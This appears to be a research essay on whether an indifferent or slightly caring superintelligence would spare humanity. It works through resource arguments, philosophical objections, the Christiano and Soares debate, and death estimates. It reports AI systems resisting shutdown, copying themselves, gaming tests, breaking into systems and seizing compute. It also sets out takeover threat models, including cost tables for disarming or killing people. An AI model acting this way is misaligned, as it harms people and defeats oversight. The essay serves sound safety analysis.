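| 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 | 999 | Leaves Earth alone |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | Leaves Earth alone |

The abundance of energy in space would not give an indifferent AI a reason to leave Earth's resources alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this argument against the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They find it implausible that taking Earth's resources would use up more than it yields, since humans already get a surplus from them without much trouble.

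Resources elsewhere could still protect Earth for a while. Suppose the agent has only one mining machine, which could collect 50 units in space in the time it needs to collect 10 on Earth. The agent would keep the machine in space, where it collects more. The model accounts for this case by requiring the plan for Earth to use only idle resources. But the protection ends once the agent has spare machines, and a machine that could copy itself from local rock would not reduce the work done in space.

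The second result also doesn't determine how much the agent takes. An AI that put one solar panel in the Sahara would satisfy it. The paper therefore adds a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which the agent takes nearly everything. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible.

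Suppose Earth is 0101, space is 0000, and the agent cares only about space. If it left Earth alone, it would have to burn two of the digits in space to change the other two, and would end up with two 1s. If it burned all four of Earth's digits instead, space would become 1111 and Earth would become XXXX.

People are not much safer with an AI that cares about Earth but wants something different there from what they want. An agent that valued 1s on Earth more than 1s in space would burn digits in space until Earth read 1111. Inhabitants who liked 0101 would lose it, just as they would with an indifferent agent. In a third result, an agent with only a slight preference about Earth still takes something from it if the agent gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose on Earth.

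Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model shows that an indifferent agent that is good at getting what it wants will leave Earth alone only if it has no use for Earth's resources or if taking them would use up too many of its own. They say that their theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The model assumes that the agent knows the results of all its actions and stands outside the universe it acts on. People can resist only by making the agent use more resources to take their region. The model therefore can't be used to predict what a real AI with limited knowledge would do.

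### People who could build a rival

Nate Soares gives a second reason an indifferent AI might kill people, which would apply even if Earth had nothing worth taking. People who had built one superintelligence could build another. They might be no threat by themselves, but a second superintelligence with different goals could compete with the first for the whole universe. Soares thinks the first AI would find it easier to take people apart than to secure everything it built against whatever they came up with next.

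This argument is about R, and the size of the universe makes it stronger. The paperclip-making AI from earlier expects to make a trillion paperclips, of which Earth's resources would provide 1,000. If people had a 1% chance of building a rival that took half of everything, the AI's expected loss would be 5 billion paperclips, five million times what it would get from Earth's resources. It would therefore act to stop people from building a rival.

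It wouldn't have to kill them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the AI could destroy their factories, confiscate the chips that already exist and watch for attempts to start again. Suppose disarming people costs 100 paperclips, guarding them afterwards costs another 100, and they still have a one in a billion chance of costing the AI half of everything. Killing everyone costs 50, but if people can still fight back, the war gives them a one in a million chance of doing the same damage. With these invented figures, the options compare as follows, leaving aside the value of Earth's resources:

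| What the AI does | Direct cost | Expected loss from people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 0 | 5,000,000,000 | 5,000,000,000 |
| Kills them while they can fight back | 50 | 500,000 | 500,050 |
| Disarms and guards them | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Disarms them, then kills them | 150 | Almost none | About 150 |

Disarming people is far better for the AI than starting a war of extermination, so the danger of a rival gives it a strong reason to take control of people and a much weaker reason to kill them. But disarming people also makes them easier to kill, and in this example the AI would save about 550 paperclips by killing them once they were disarmed. That is a trivial amount to an AI with a trillion paperclips, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo it.

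The fight might be harder for a superintelligence than these figures suggest. Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence isn't the same as power. By the time a superintelligence exists, the world might also contain billions of other highly capable AI agents, some of which could help people resist it. Cheap language models could read its messages and memory for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep the other agents on humanity's side, and that they might work together and leave people out.

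If Kraus is right, an AI that tried to take over might lose, or might decide not to try. This protects people less after a takeover, when the AI has already beaten or won over anyone who could have defended them. But the threat of a rival would probably be most urgent before a takeover, while other companies were close to finishing their own superintelligences. An AI might therefore take a serious risk to stop them. If rival AIs already existed, killing people wouldn't remove them, and making a deal with them might work better.

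### Whether the AI would always want more

Everything so far assumes that the AI has a use for more resources or security. An AI with a job it could finish might have no reason to take the Earth. For example, if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, it would need only a roll of wire.

Bostrom considers this example and isn't reassured. After making the paperclips, an AI maximizing its chance of success could count them again, then build better instruments to check each paperclip against the specification. Each test would add less certainty than the last, but an AI with no better use for its resources would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

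A small goal is therefore not enough, because the AI also has to be willing to stop. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that agents could satisfice, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer content with a 99% chance of success would make the 32 paperclips, count them once and stop.

But satisficing only determines which plans are acceptable, not which of them the agent will choose. Making 32 paperclips from a roll of wire is good enough, and so is turning the Earth into a factory that makes and inspects paperclips. In his MIRI essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky adds that an easygoing AI might build a successor that isn't easygoing, just as a very lazy person might find it easiest to create hard-working genies to serve them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point, calling a powerful goal-seeking helper a surefire way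 to satisfice.

This shows that a satisficing AI could be dangerous, but not that it would be. If the AI only has to make 32 paperclips, bending some wire is easier than designing a new mind. The objection is stronger for a task like curing cancer, which a satisficing AI might be unable to finish without a more determined helper. Designers could try to count the helper's effort and resources as the AI's own, but the AI would then have a reason to look for helpers the rule didn't cover.

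They could also limit how far ahead the AI looks. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020) describes a design called BoMAI, which works in a sealed room with a human operator. It tries to get as much reward as possible in the current session, which ends when the operator leaves. In theory, once it has learned enough, it becomes indifferent to gaining power outside the room, because that power couldn't bring it more reward before the session ended. An AI like this would have no use for the Sun, even if it was extremely good at its work.

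Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies will settle for easygoing AIs. They train AIs to solve harder and harder problems, and this training rewards AIs that notice their mistakes, go back and try something else. His example from 2024 is OpenAI's o1, which was taking a hacking test when the computer it was meant to break into failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the computer itself and had it print the answer. He also compares AIs to Stockfish, a chess program that tries to keep every pawn because it runs a general search for winning moves. A version that gave pawns away when it was sure to win would be more complicated to build.

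He argues that the market pushes in the same direction. An AI that doesn't try hard can't solve difficult problems, so it earns less money, and its makers or their competitors will build another. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and never bothered anyone, its makers would regard it as a failure and start again.

This is a good argument that companies will build persistent AIs, but an AI can be persistent without wanting ever more. Stockfish plays for every advantage until the game is over and then stops. It never tries to take over other computers to improve its play, because it searches only through chess moves. An AI that plans in the real world could consider doing that, but it could also work tirelessly at a task without having any plans for afterwards.

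Yudkowsky separately argues that an AI might always want more. He expects training to produce a messy collection of perhaps a hundred desires. Even if 99 of them are easy to satisfy, the AI has a reason to enclose the whole Sun if it can always satisfy the last one slightly better by using more energy. He thinks at least one such desire is likely because a desire about the whole world is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it on anything like a superintelligence, and the same messy collection might include some slight concern for people.

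If there were several superintelligences, one could threaten humanity even if the others wanted little. If eleven were content with a few power stations each and the twelfth wanted everything, the twelfth could take whatever the others hadn't claimed, including the Earth, unless they cared enough to stop it.

### Doubts from philosophers

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. A billion dollars would help him do what he wants, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted to calculate pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to reuse humanity's atoms. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something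 the agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what the downsides are without assuming something about the AI's desires.

He then uses decision theory to see what follows if we know nothing about those desires. He imagines drawing them at random from all the desires an AI could have, so that every complete way the world might turn out gets its own score, and knowing one score reveals nothing about the others. In a single decision between two options, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. With n options, the chance that it chooses any particular one is at least

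$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. Random desires do favour some choices over others. They favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve the AI's present desires, and options that give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no such bias towards staying alive or acquiring resources. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

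Even if he is right, equal odds aren't very reassuring. If the only choice were whether to take Earth's resources or leave them alone, an AI with random desires would take them half the time.

His way of drawing desires at random also leaves out much of what makes resources useful. An AI that wants paperclips gives similar scores to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, so it benefits from anything that helps make more. If each world's score is unrelated to the others, there may be nothing for the AI to make more of. An AI would also acquire resources mainly to use them in later decisions. Suppose taking Earth's resources would let an AI choose among ten futures, while leaving them alone would let it choose between two others. With desires drawn at random, each of the twelve is equally likely to be its favourite. If it can bring about any of them with certainty, there is a 10 in 12 chance,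 or 83%, that it takes the resources.

This is the bias towards having more choices that Gallow himself found. He says it isn't the same as a bias towards resources or power, because the option with more choices may not be the one that brings either. That's true, but resources are an unusually reliable way to get more choices. When a critic pressed him about an AI that gathers power early and uses it later, Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what random desires would lead it to do.

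In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, since it's often impossible to say which option gives an AI more power without knowing what it wants. Control of the world's armies might be more useful for one goal and control of its chip factories for another. He thinks the claim predicts more when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, presumably because near-absolute power would include both. An AI that had taken over the world would be in that position, so his doubts are least reassuring about the kind of AI that would be most dangerous to people.

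In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe must show that AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future, not just that they would find power useful or pursue some of it. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

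Thorstad is also sceptical of arguments that count possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved, roughly, that if an AI's rewards are shuffled among the outcomes it could reach, most shuffles favour actions that keep more outcomes open. Turning the AI off leaves only one outcome, so under most shuffles it would avoid being turned off. Thorstad replies that the number of dangerous goals an AI could have doesn't show that it is likely to have one. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he narrowly escaped having the opposite preference. Listing the many other crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

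He proposes replacing the off switch with a place called Dreamland, which an AI can enter but never leave. Inside, the AI can move among a huge number of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most AIs would go in, which would make the problem easy to solve. If that seems absurd because one sheep is much like another, then counting the available states is not a good way to predict what an AI would do.

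This is a strong objection to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting all the goals it might have had. It is a weaker objection to the region model, which starts with an agent that is already indifferent to Earth instead of counting goals. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about the people he would hurt, and an indifferent AI has no such reason. His argument therefore suggests that developers are less likely to build an indifferent superintelligence, but it gives little reason to expect that one would leave people alone if it were built.

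An AI's goals might also change over time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent doesn't have to preserve its goals to be good at choosing means to an end. If they are right, an AI that started out indifferent to people might come to care about them, but it could just as easily adopt a new goal that leaves it equally indifferent.

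### What current systems do

The clearest reported case of an AI taking resources it hadn't been given comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In *Let It Flow* (2025), its researchers describe using trial and error to train an AI agent to write and run software. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers traced it to the agent, which had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. They say it was not instructed to do this. This is one company's account of its own system, and it doesn't establish why the agent took the processors.

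Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in charge of characters in a simulated world where characters died if they ran out of energy. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack each other. They often shared when energy was plentiful, but attack rates rose above 80% in the strongest models when it was extremely scarce. In another test, the experimenters told characters to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly area, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%. Nobody had told the models to value survival, but they had learned from human writing, which contains many stories about starving people fighting over food, so they may have been acting out a familiar plot.

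Other studies test whether AIs resist being turned off, which matters here because an AI can't acquire anything once it's off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 some simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs, and in 7 out of 100 when told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, repeated the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the sabotage disappeared when they told the model that the shutdown mattered more than the maths. Much of the sabotage may therefore have come from confusion about what the user wanted, but confusion can't explain all of it, because Palisade later found that some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction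 not to.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested a version of the language model Qwen3 on scenarios that gave it a chance to avoid shutdown, copy itself or pursue similar goals. It did so about 82% of the time after a short text that encouraged such behaviour, and about 3% of the time after one that discouraged it. A model this easy to steer doesn't seem to have a strong tendency of its own to seek power. This is good news about present models, provided the person writing the instructions wants the AI to avoid such behaviour.

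METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. So AIs can already go far beyond what people have allowed them to do to get something useful for a task. But the agents were working on a test set by people, and getting a good score doesn't require a planet's resources. The break-in is therefore weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would have goals that it could always advance with more resources, or whether it would be indifferent to the people using those resources.

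## How little care would be enough

If an AI cared about people even slightly, it would start to matter that sparing them takes few resources. Bernard Arnault, the billionaire in Yudkowsky's MIRI essay, would give up the $77.18 if he valued a stranger's survival at just $78.

In 2023 Paul Christiano commented on an essay by Nate Soares, and the two argued at length about whether a superintelligence would have even that much concern for people. Christiano objected to the idea that an AI would probably care so little about people, one way or the other, that it would use them for their atoms. He didn't claim that a takeover would be safe.

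Christiano measured kindness as the share of its resources an agent would devote to helping existing weak agents get what they want. He had in mind tiny shares, such as a trillionth. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, those alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to care that much and about what "the right way" would require.

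### What a small share would pay for

An AI that wants as much of the universe as possible loses about one part in five billion of it for each year that sparing people delays it, so a share of its resources translates into a length of time:

| Share of resources the AI would give up for people | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| One trillionth | Less than 2 days |
| One billionth | 5 years |
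| One millionth | 5,000 years |

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. A month's delay would lose it about 17 trillionths of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth of them for people therefore wouldn't accept the delay, but one willing to give up a billionth would accept a loss about 60 times as large. When Soares suggested that an AI might only store people's brains, Christiano thought this was a real possibility if it cared about people at the level of a trillionth, but that at a billionth people wouldn't have to die at all.

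Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give similar figures. He thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth.

### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano's main evidence is humans, who he thinks would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting whatever weak agents happen to exist. Since humans are also the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than humans.

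Humans are only one example, which is weak evidence, and people may treat their own quirks as normal. It would be a mistake, for instance, to expect AIs to enjoy art because humans do. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, so our own kindness isn't why we ask about kindness. This answers the charge of bias, but the evidence still comes from only one example.

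He also argues that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely they are to include some kindness, because an AI with many unrelated desires has many chances to end up with one that favours people. Such a desire would be too weak to hurt the AI's performance much during training, so training would do little to remove it.

According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of them. They lived among allies, understood other people by imagining themselves in their place, and adopted religions that taught them to be good. On this view, an alien species might have a 5% chance of becoming kind by a similar route, and an AI almost none.

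Christiano thinks this list supports his view, because if ten separate things can each make a mind kinder, another mind is likely to have some of them. For example, an AI with an independent 30% chance of having each one would have only a 3% chance of having none. But the chances may not be independent. Most of the items come from living in small groups of animals that needed each other, and an AI without that history might lack all of them.

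AI training might supply other sources of kindness. Developers train AIs to imitate human writing, then reward them for treating people well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that a language model learns concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in its training. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genes until recently, so evolution couldn't make them care about spreading their genes as such. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks that early understanding makes it more likely to end up caring.

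He also complains that pessimists count AI misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it's easy. That is fair, though good behaviour is weaker evidence when the AI has nothing to gain by behaving badly.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still dim, and had little time to remove kindness once they were clever enough to see when it didn't benefit them, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano doesn't think this would remove kindness unless kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training. But he concedes that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability will eventually stop being kind. The outcome may therefore depend on what companies train their AIs to do. Years of training to beat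 competitors or win wars would remove more kindness than years of training to help patients.

### Pseudokindness

Soares replied that helping weak agents get what they want could mean many different things, most of which would be bad for people. He calls this kind of help "pseudokindness" because "kindness" makes it sound better than it might be.

For example, an AI might use its trillionth to grant people's wishes. Perhaps only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It's also unclear how the AI would satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether it would let the baby grow up.

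He doubts that even humans are pseudokind. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He would then be spending the money on fish without giving existing fish what they want now. Similarly, even if an AI set aside a small share of its resources for something like humanity, it might use them on a version of humanity that it liked better.

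In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky compare an AI's care for humans to people's care for nature. Even people who want to preserve nature might get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat other insects alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise remove whatever it disliked about us. It might also decide that every animal counts nearly equally as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations and don't predict that an AI would do either.

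They also distinguish an AI that gives a low weight to everything people value from one that has picked up only some of those values. The first kind might well leave us a pleasant corner of the universe. An AI of the second kind that shared all our values except our liking for novelty might work out the best possible day and make everyone live it again and again.

Christiano thinks Soares greatly exaggerates how hard it is to help someone without doing something they consider as bad as murder. When people try to help a creature and it hates what they are doing, they usually try something else. He imagines a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another is sure the humans will transform their society in a way that is as bad as death. Christiano thinks the first is more reasonable, because humans could talk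 to the species and would give some weight to its wish to run its own affairs.

Soares was more worried that people might agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers with unlimited power, for instance, might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. Christiano answered that an AI can avoid killing people without working out what they would want after perfect reflection.

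Christiano has the better argument about survival. An AI that understood people well enough to take over the world would know that they don't want to die, and if it cared about their preferences at all, this would be one of the clearest for it to act on. Soares's argument is stronger about how the AI would treat the people it kept alive. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view during the exchange, saying he now saw at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

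Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt. He expects the idea of kindness to existing creatures to stop making sense to a mind as it becomes more powerful and thinks harder about it. People in the past might have found it strange that their descendants would do nothing for the gods of the sky, but those descendants stopped believing in such gods. In the same way, an AI could come to regard "existing weak agents" as a confused category and prefer to be kind to minds it hadn't created yet. Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, choose to end the lives of people who wanted to live, though neither he nor Habryka can observe what a mind would conclude after thinking for a million years.

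### A share of resources or a slight preference

A superintelligence that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily give them even a small share of its resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example that if a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple is worth 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

In mathematical terms, let x be the fraction of its resources that an AI spends on its own projects, y the fraction it spends on people, and w the weight it gives to people. If each doubling of either fraction is worth the same to it, its total score is

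$$U = (1-w)\ln x + w \ln y, \qquad x + y = 1$$

and the best choice is y = w. An AI with a weight of one billionth would give people exactly one billionth of everything. But if every additional unit is worth as much as the last, the score becomes

$$U = (1-w)\,x + w\,y$$

and people get nothing unless w is more than one half.

An AI's concern for people might instead be limited to avoiding their deaths. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points from every star it can use. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. If the average galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI loses 8 million stars in about 14 minutes of delay, so it would kill everyone if sparing them delayed it by an hour.

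Greenblatt replied to the fruit example that he meant AIs that would actually give up a billionth of their resources, even after discovering how much they had. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no reason to favour existing people. But he thinks many minds aren't like that, and that even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

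His critics accept that humans and committees often divide their resources this way, but see no reason to expect it of an AI. Christiano's estimates depend heavily on which side is right. A million weak desires can help people if each gets its own small budget, but may do nothing if they all have to compete with the AI's favourite project for every star.

### How people treat weaker animals

Humans seem to set aside budgets of this kind. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and others, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019. That was about 0.15% of the world economy, or roughly 1,500 times Christiano's millionth.

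Much of that money wasn't spent out of concern for animals. About $27 billion went on protecting natural areas such as forests that supply people with clean water, and governments fund national parks partly because voters enjoy visiting them. Charities and private donors contributed between $1.7 billion and $3.5 billion, or 19 to 40 millionths of the economy. Some donors presumably gave only because they like knowing that tigers exist.

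Money spent on farmed animals is better evidence of concern for the animals themselves, because donors rarely see them. Charities that campaign for farmed animals spend perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year, or two or three millionths of the world economy. So Christiano's claim holds even on this strict test, but only narrowly. Welfare laws add to this spending. For instance, the European Union banned bare battery cages for hens from 2012, which made eggs more expensive to produce.

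These budgets have not been enough to protect most animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, so campaigners have less than half a cent to spend per animal. The egg industry also kills around 7 billion male chicks a year soon after they hatch, because they can't lay eggs. Machines can identify the males before they hatch, which adds around a cent to the price of an egg. At that price, sparing all the chicks would cost about 150 millionths of the world economy. Germany and France have banned the killing, but most countries haven't.

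People harm wild animals mainly as a side effect of other activities. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed more than 48,000 species as threatened with extinction, out of about 172,000 it had assessed. Farming, logging and hunting cause much of this threat, although few farmers or loggers want a species to die out. *Financing Nature* estimated that governments spent $274 billion to $542 billion in 2019 on farming, forestry and fishing subsidies that harm biodiversity, at least twice what the world spent on conserving it.

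Christiano claims only that people will make a trivial effort for weaker creatures, so factory farming doesn't refute him. He says people kill cows to get something they want and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Replacing all meat would take far more than a millionth of people's resources, whereas sparing humanity might take less than a billionth of an AI's. People can also tell an AI what they want, which a chicken can't do.

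But the chicks show that even a cheap improvement may not happen if nobody with enough power prioritizes it. They also show that a species can be kind overall and still do little for a particular creature. Similarly, an AI that gave a millionth of its resources to weak agents might leave very little for humans if it had a billion other kinds of creature to look after.

### How current models value human lives

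Researchers can ask existing language models to choose between outcomes, though they can't measure what a superintelligence would care about. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of choosing A wouldn't look like a real preference.

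The researchers then tested whether the answers fitted a consistent scale. They gave each outcome an average utility m and a variance v, which allows for inconsistent answers, and chose the values that best matched the following formula for the chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y:

$$P = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If saving a life had an average utility of 2 and receiving some sum of money had an average utility of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model would choose to save the life about 84% of the time.

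Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of the values they found were disturbing. In some cases, a model valued its own existence more than human well-being.

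A consistent scale also lets us calculate exchange rates. If a model is equally likely to choose one saved life or $10 million, the exchange rate is $10 million per life. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested whether such rates stayed the same across contexts. In the median case, the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. The rankings were least stable for outcomes involving human lives and the model's own survival, which matter most here.

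A factor of 1.89 makes little difference to Christiano's argument, because he and his opponents disagree about whether an AI's concern for people will be above or below one part in a trillion. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also cites earlier work in which different models all ranked saving a life above receiving money. The measurements would be much less useful if the models had no stable values.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers asked models to choose between violations of different moral values in sets of short stories. They used the probability a model gave to the first word, or part of a word, of each answer to calculate how likely that answer was. When they combined a model's answers across sets, the ranking was consistent but didn't match the model's choices in any single set.

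An invented example shows how averaging can do this. The percentages below are how often a model considers one wrong worse than another in two sets of stories:

| Comparison | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty worse than cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cheating worse than disloyalty | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Cruelty worse than disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

On average, cruelty ranks as the worst, followed by cheating and then disloyalty. But the model's choices are circular in both sets. In the first, it picks cruelty as worse than cheating, cheating as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than cruelty. *Utility Engineering* used different questions, so this doesn't prove that the same thing happened there, but an overall scale isn't enough to show that a model applies it in each decision.

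All three studies also rely on imaginary choices that have no consequences for the model. Training rewards chatbots for saying that human lives matter, so we would expect such answers both from a model that cares about people and from one that has only learned what to say. None of the studies tests the situation Christiano and Soares were discussing, in which an AI controls everything and has to give up a billionth of it for people.

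### When slight care isn't enough

Even an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for people might kill most of them while taking over. If killing them raised its chance of success by one percentage point, this would be worth 1% of everything it hoped to gain, or ten million times what it would give up for them.

Christiano thinks deaths of this kind are more likely with a relatively weak AI. It might have to threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threats, or be unable to make sure they were harmless without killing them. A much stronger AI could protect itself with less than a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, but that an AI might do better by killing fewer, because it could keep some human allies while it still needed them.

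Industry could also kill people if the AI was in too much of a hurry to protect them. Christiano finds it more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck Earth's climate than that a Dyson swarm would kill people by blocking the Sun. Slight care could normally prevent this, since a patient AI loses so little from a month's delay. But if the AI was so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it valued, it wouldn't wait for the sake of people who got only a billionth of its concern. Several AIs racing each other would also be under pressure to hurry, even if all of them were patient.

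Competition might also favour AIs that don't care about people. If AIs build other AIs over many generations, those that devote no resources to people could gradually crowd out the rest. Greenblatt answers that an AI can care about people and still put its long-term power first, so it could act as ruthlessly as its rivals until it was secure. But people might not survive that ruthless period, even if the AI still cared about them.

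An AI could also have preferences about people or Earth that outweigh its wish to keep people alive. It might want to turn this particular planet into a data centre, or it might dislike us. If its training can leave it with a slight wish for people to survive, it can also leave it with a slight wish for something incompatible with their survival. When sparing people would take almost none of its resources, even a very weak preference in either direction could decide what happens to them.

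### Estimates of how many people would die

These estimates all assume that AIs have taken over, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Who | Estimate if AIs take over |
|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt | About half of all people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| John Clark Levin | About 89% of people die on average |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain that everyone dies |

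In a separate list of forecasts in 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. He warned readers not to take the figures too seriously, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. He thinks the main reason people might survive is that AIs would care about them slightly, whether from messy values, ordinary morality or bargains with others.

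In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which gives about a 70% chance that people survive the AIs' industrial expansion. He raises this to 75% because the motive might be strong, or the AIs might not want to expand quickly. The remaining 25% is the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Deaths during the takeover and deliberate killing bring the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of humanity killed to about half.

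He defines death broadly enough to include changing someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. His definition of extinction includes any that happens within 300 years of the takeover.

The 85% is the most important number in this calculation, and Greenblatt based it more on the possibility that someone else would reward AIs for keeping people alive than on AIs caring about people. In a later discussion, he gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to use more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He also somewhat raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, to about 35%.

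Levin gives a higher estimate in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He argues that people would resist as the oceans boiled, so they would either stop the AI early or force it to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Similarly, hospitals and armies keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise very quickly.

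Levin gives a 29% chance that almost everyone dies, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% do, and a 63% chance that less than 1% do. These figures also cover futures without a takeover. His 89% follows if the 63% contains no takeovers and about half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 0.89. In that case, he gives almost no probability to an AI taking over and letting most people live, which Christiano and Greenblatt consider fairly likely. His argument about resistance is also weaker if the AI gains power gradually with human help, because people might not realise they needed to fight until they no longer could.

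Yudkowsky and Soares put their view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares was less certain in his exchange with Christiano, where he said he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on people simply ending up dead. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dying. Soares doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an improved imitation of humanity, and he thinks most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran copies of their brains. He accepts that AIs might keep such copies, but doesn't think he needs to mention this every time he warns people that they could die.

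Christiano thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty does little to help their cause. A 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions is already an excellent reason to prevent one, and he says that insisting on 100% leads them into arguments where they look unreasonable.

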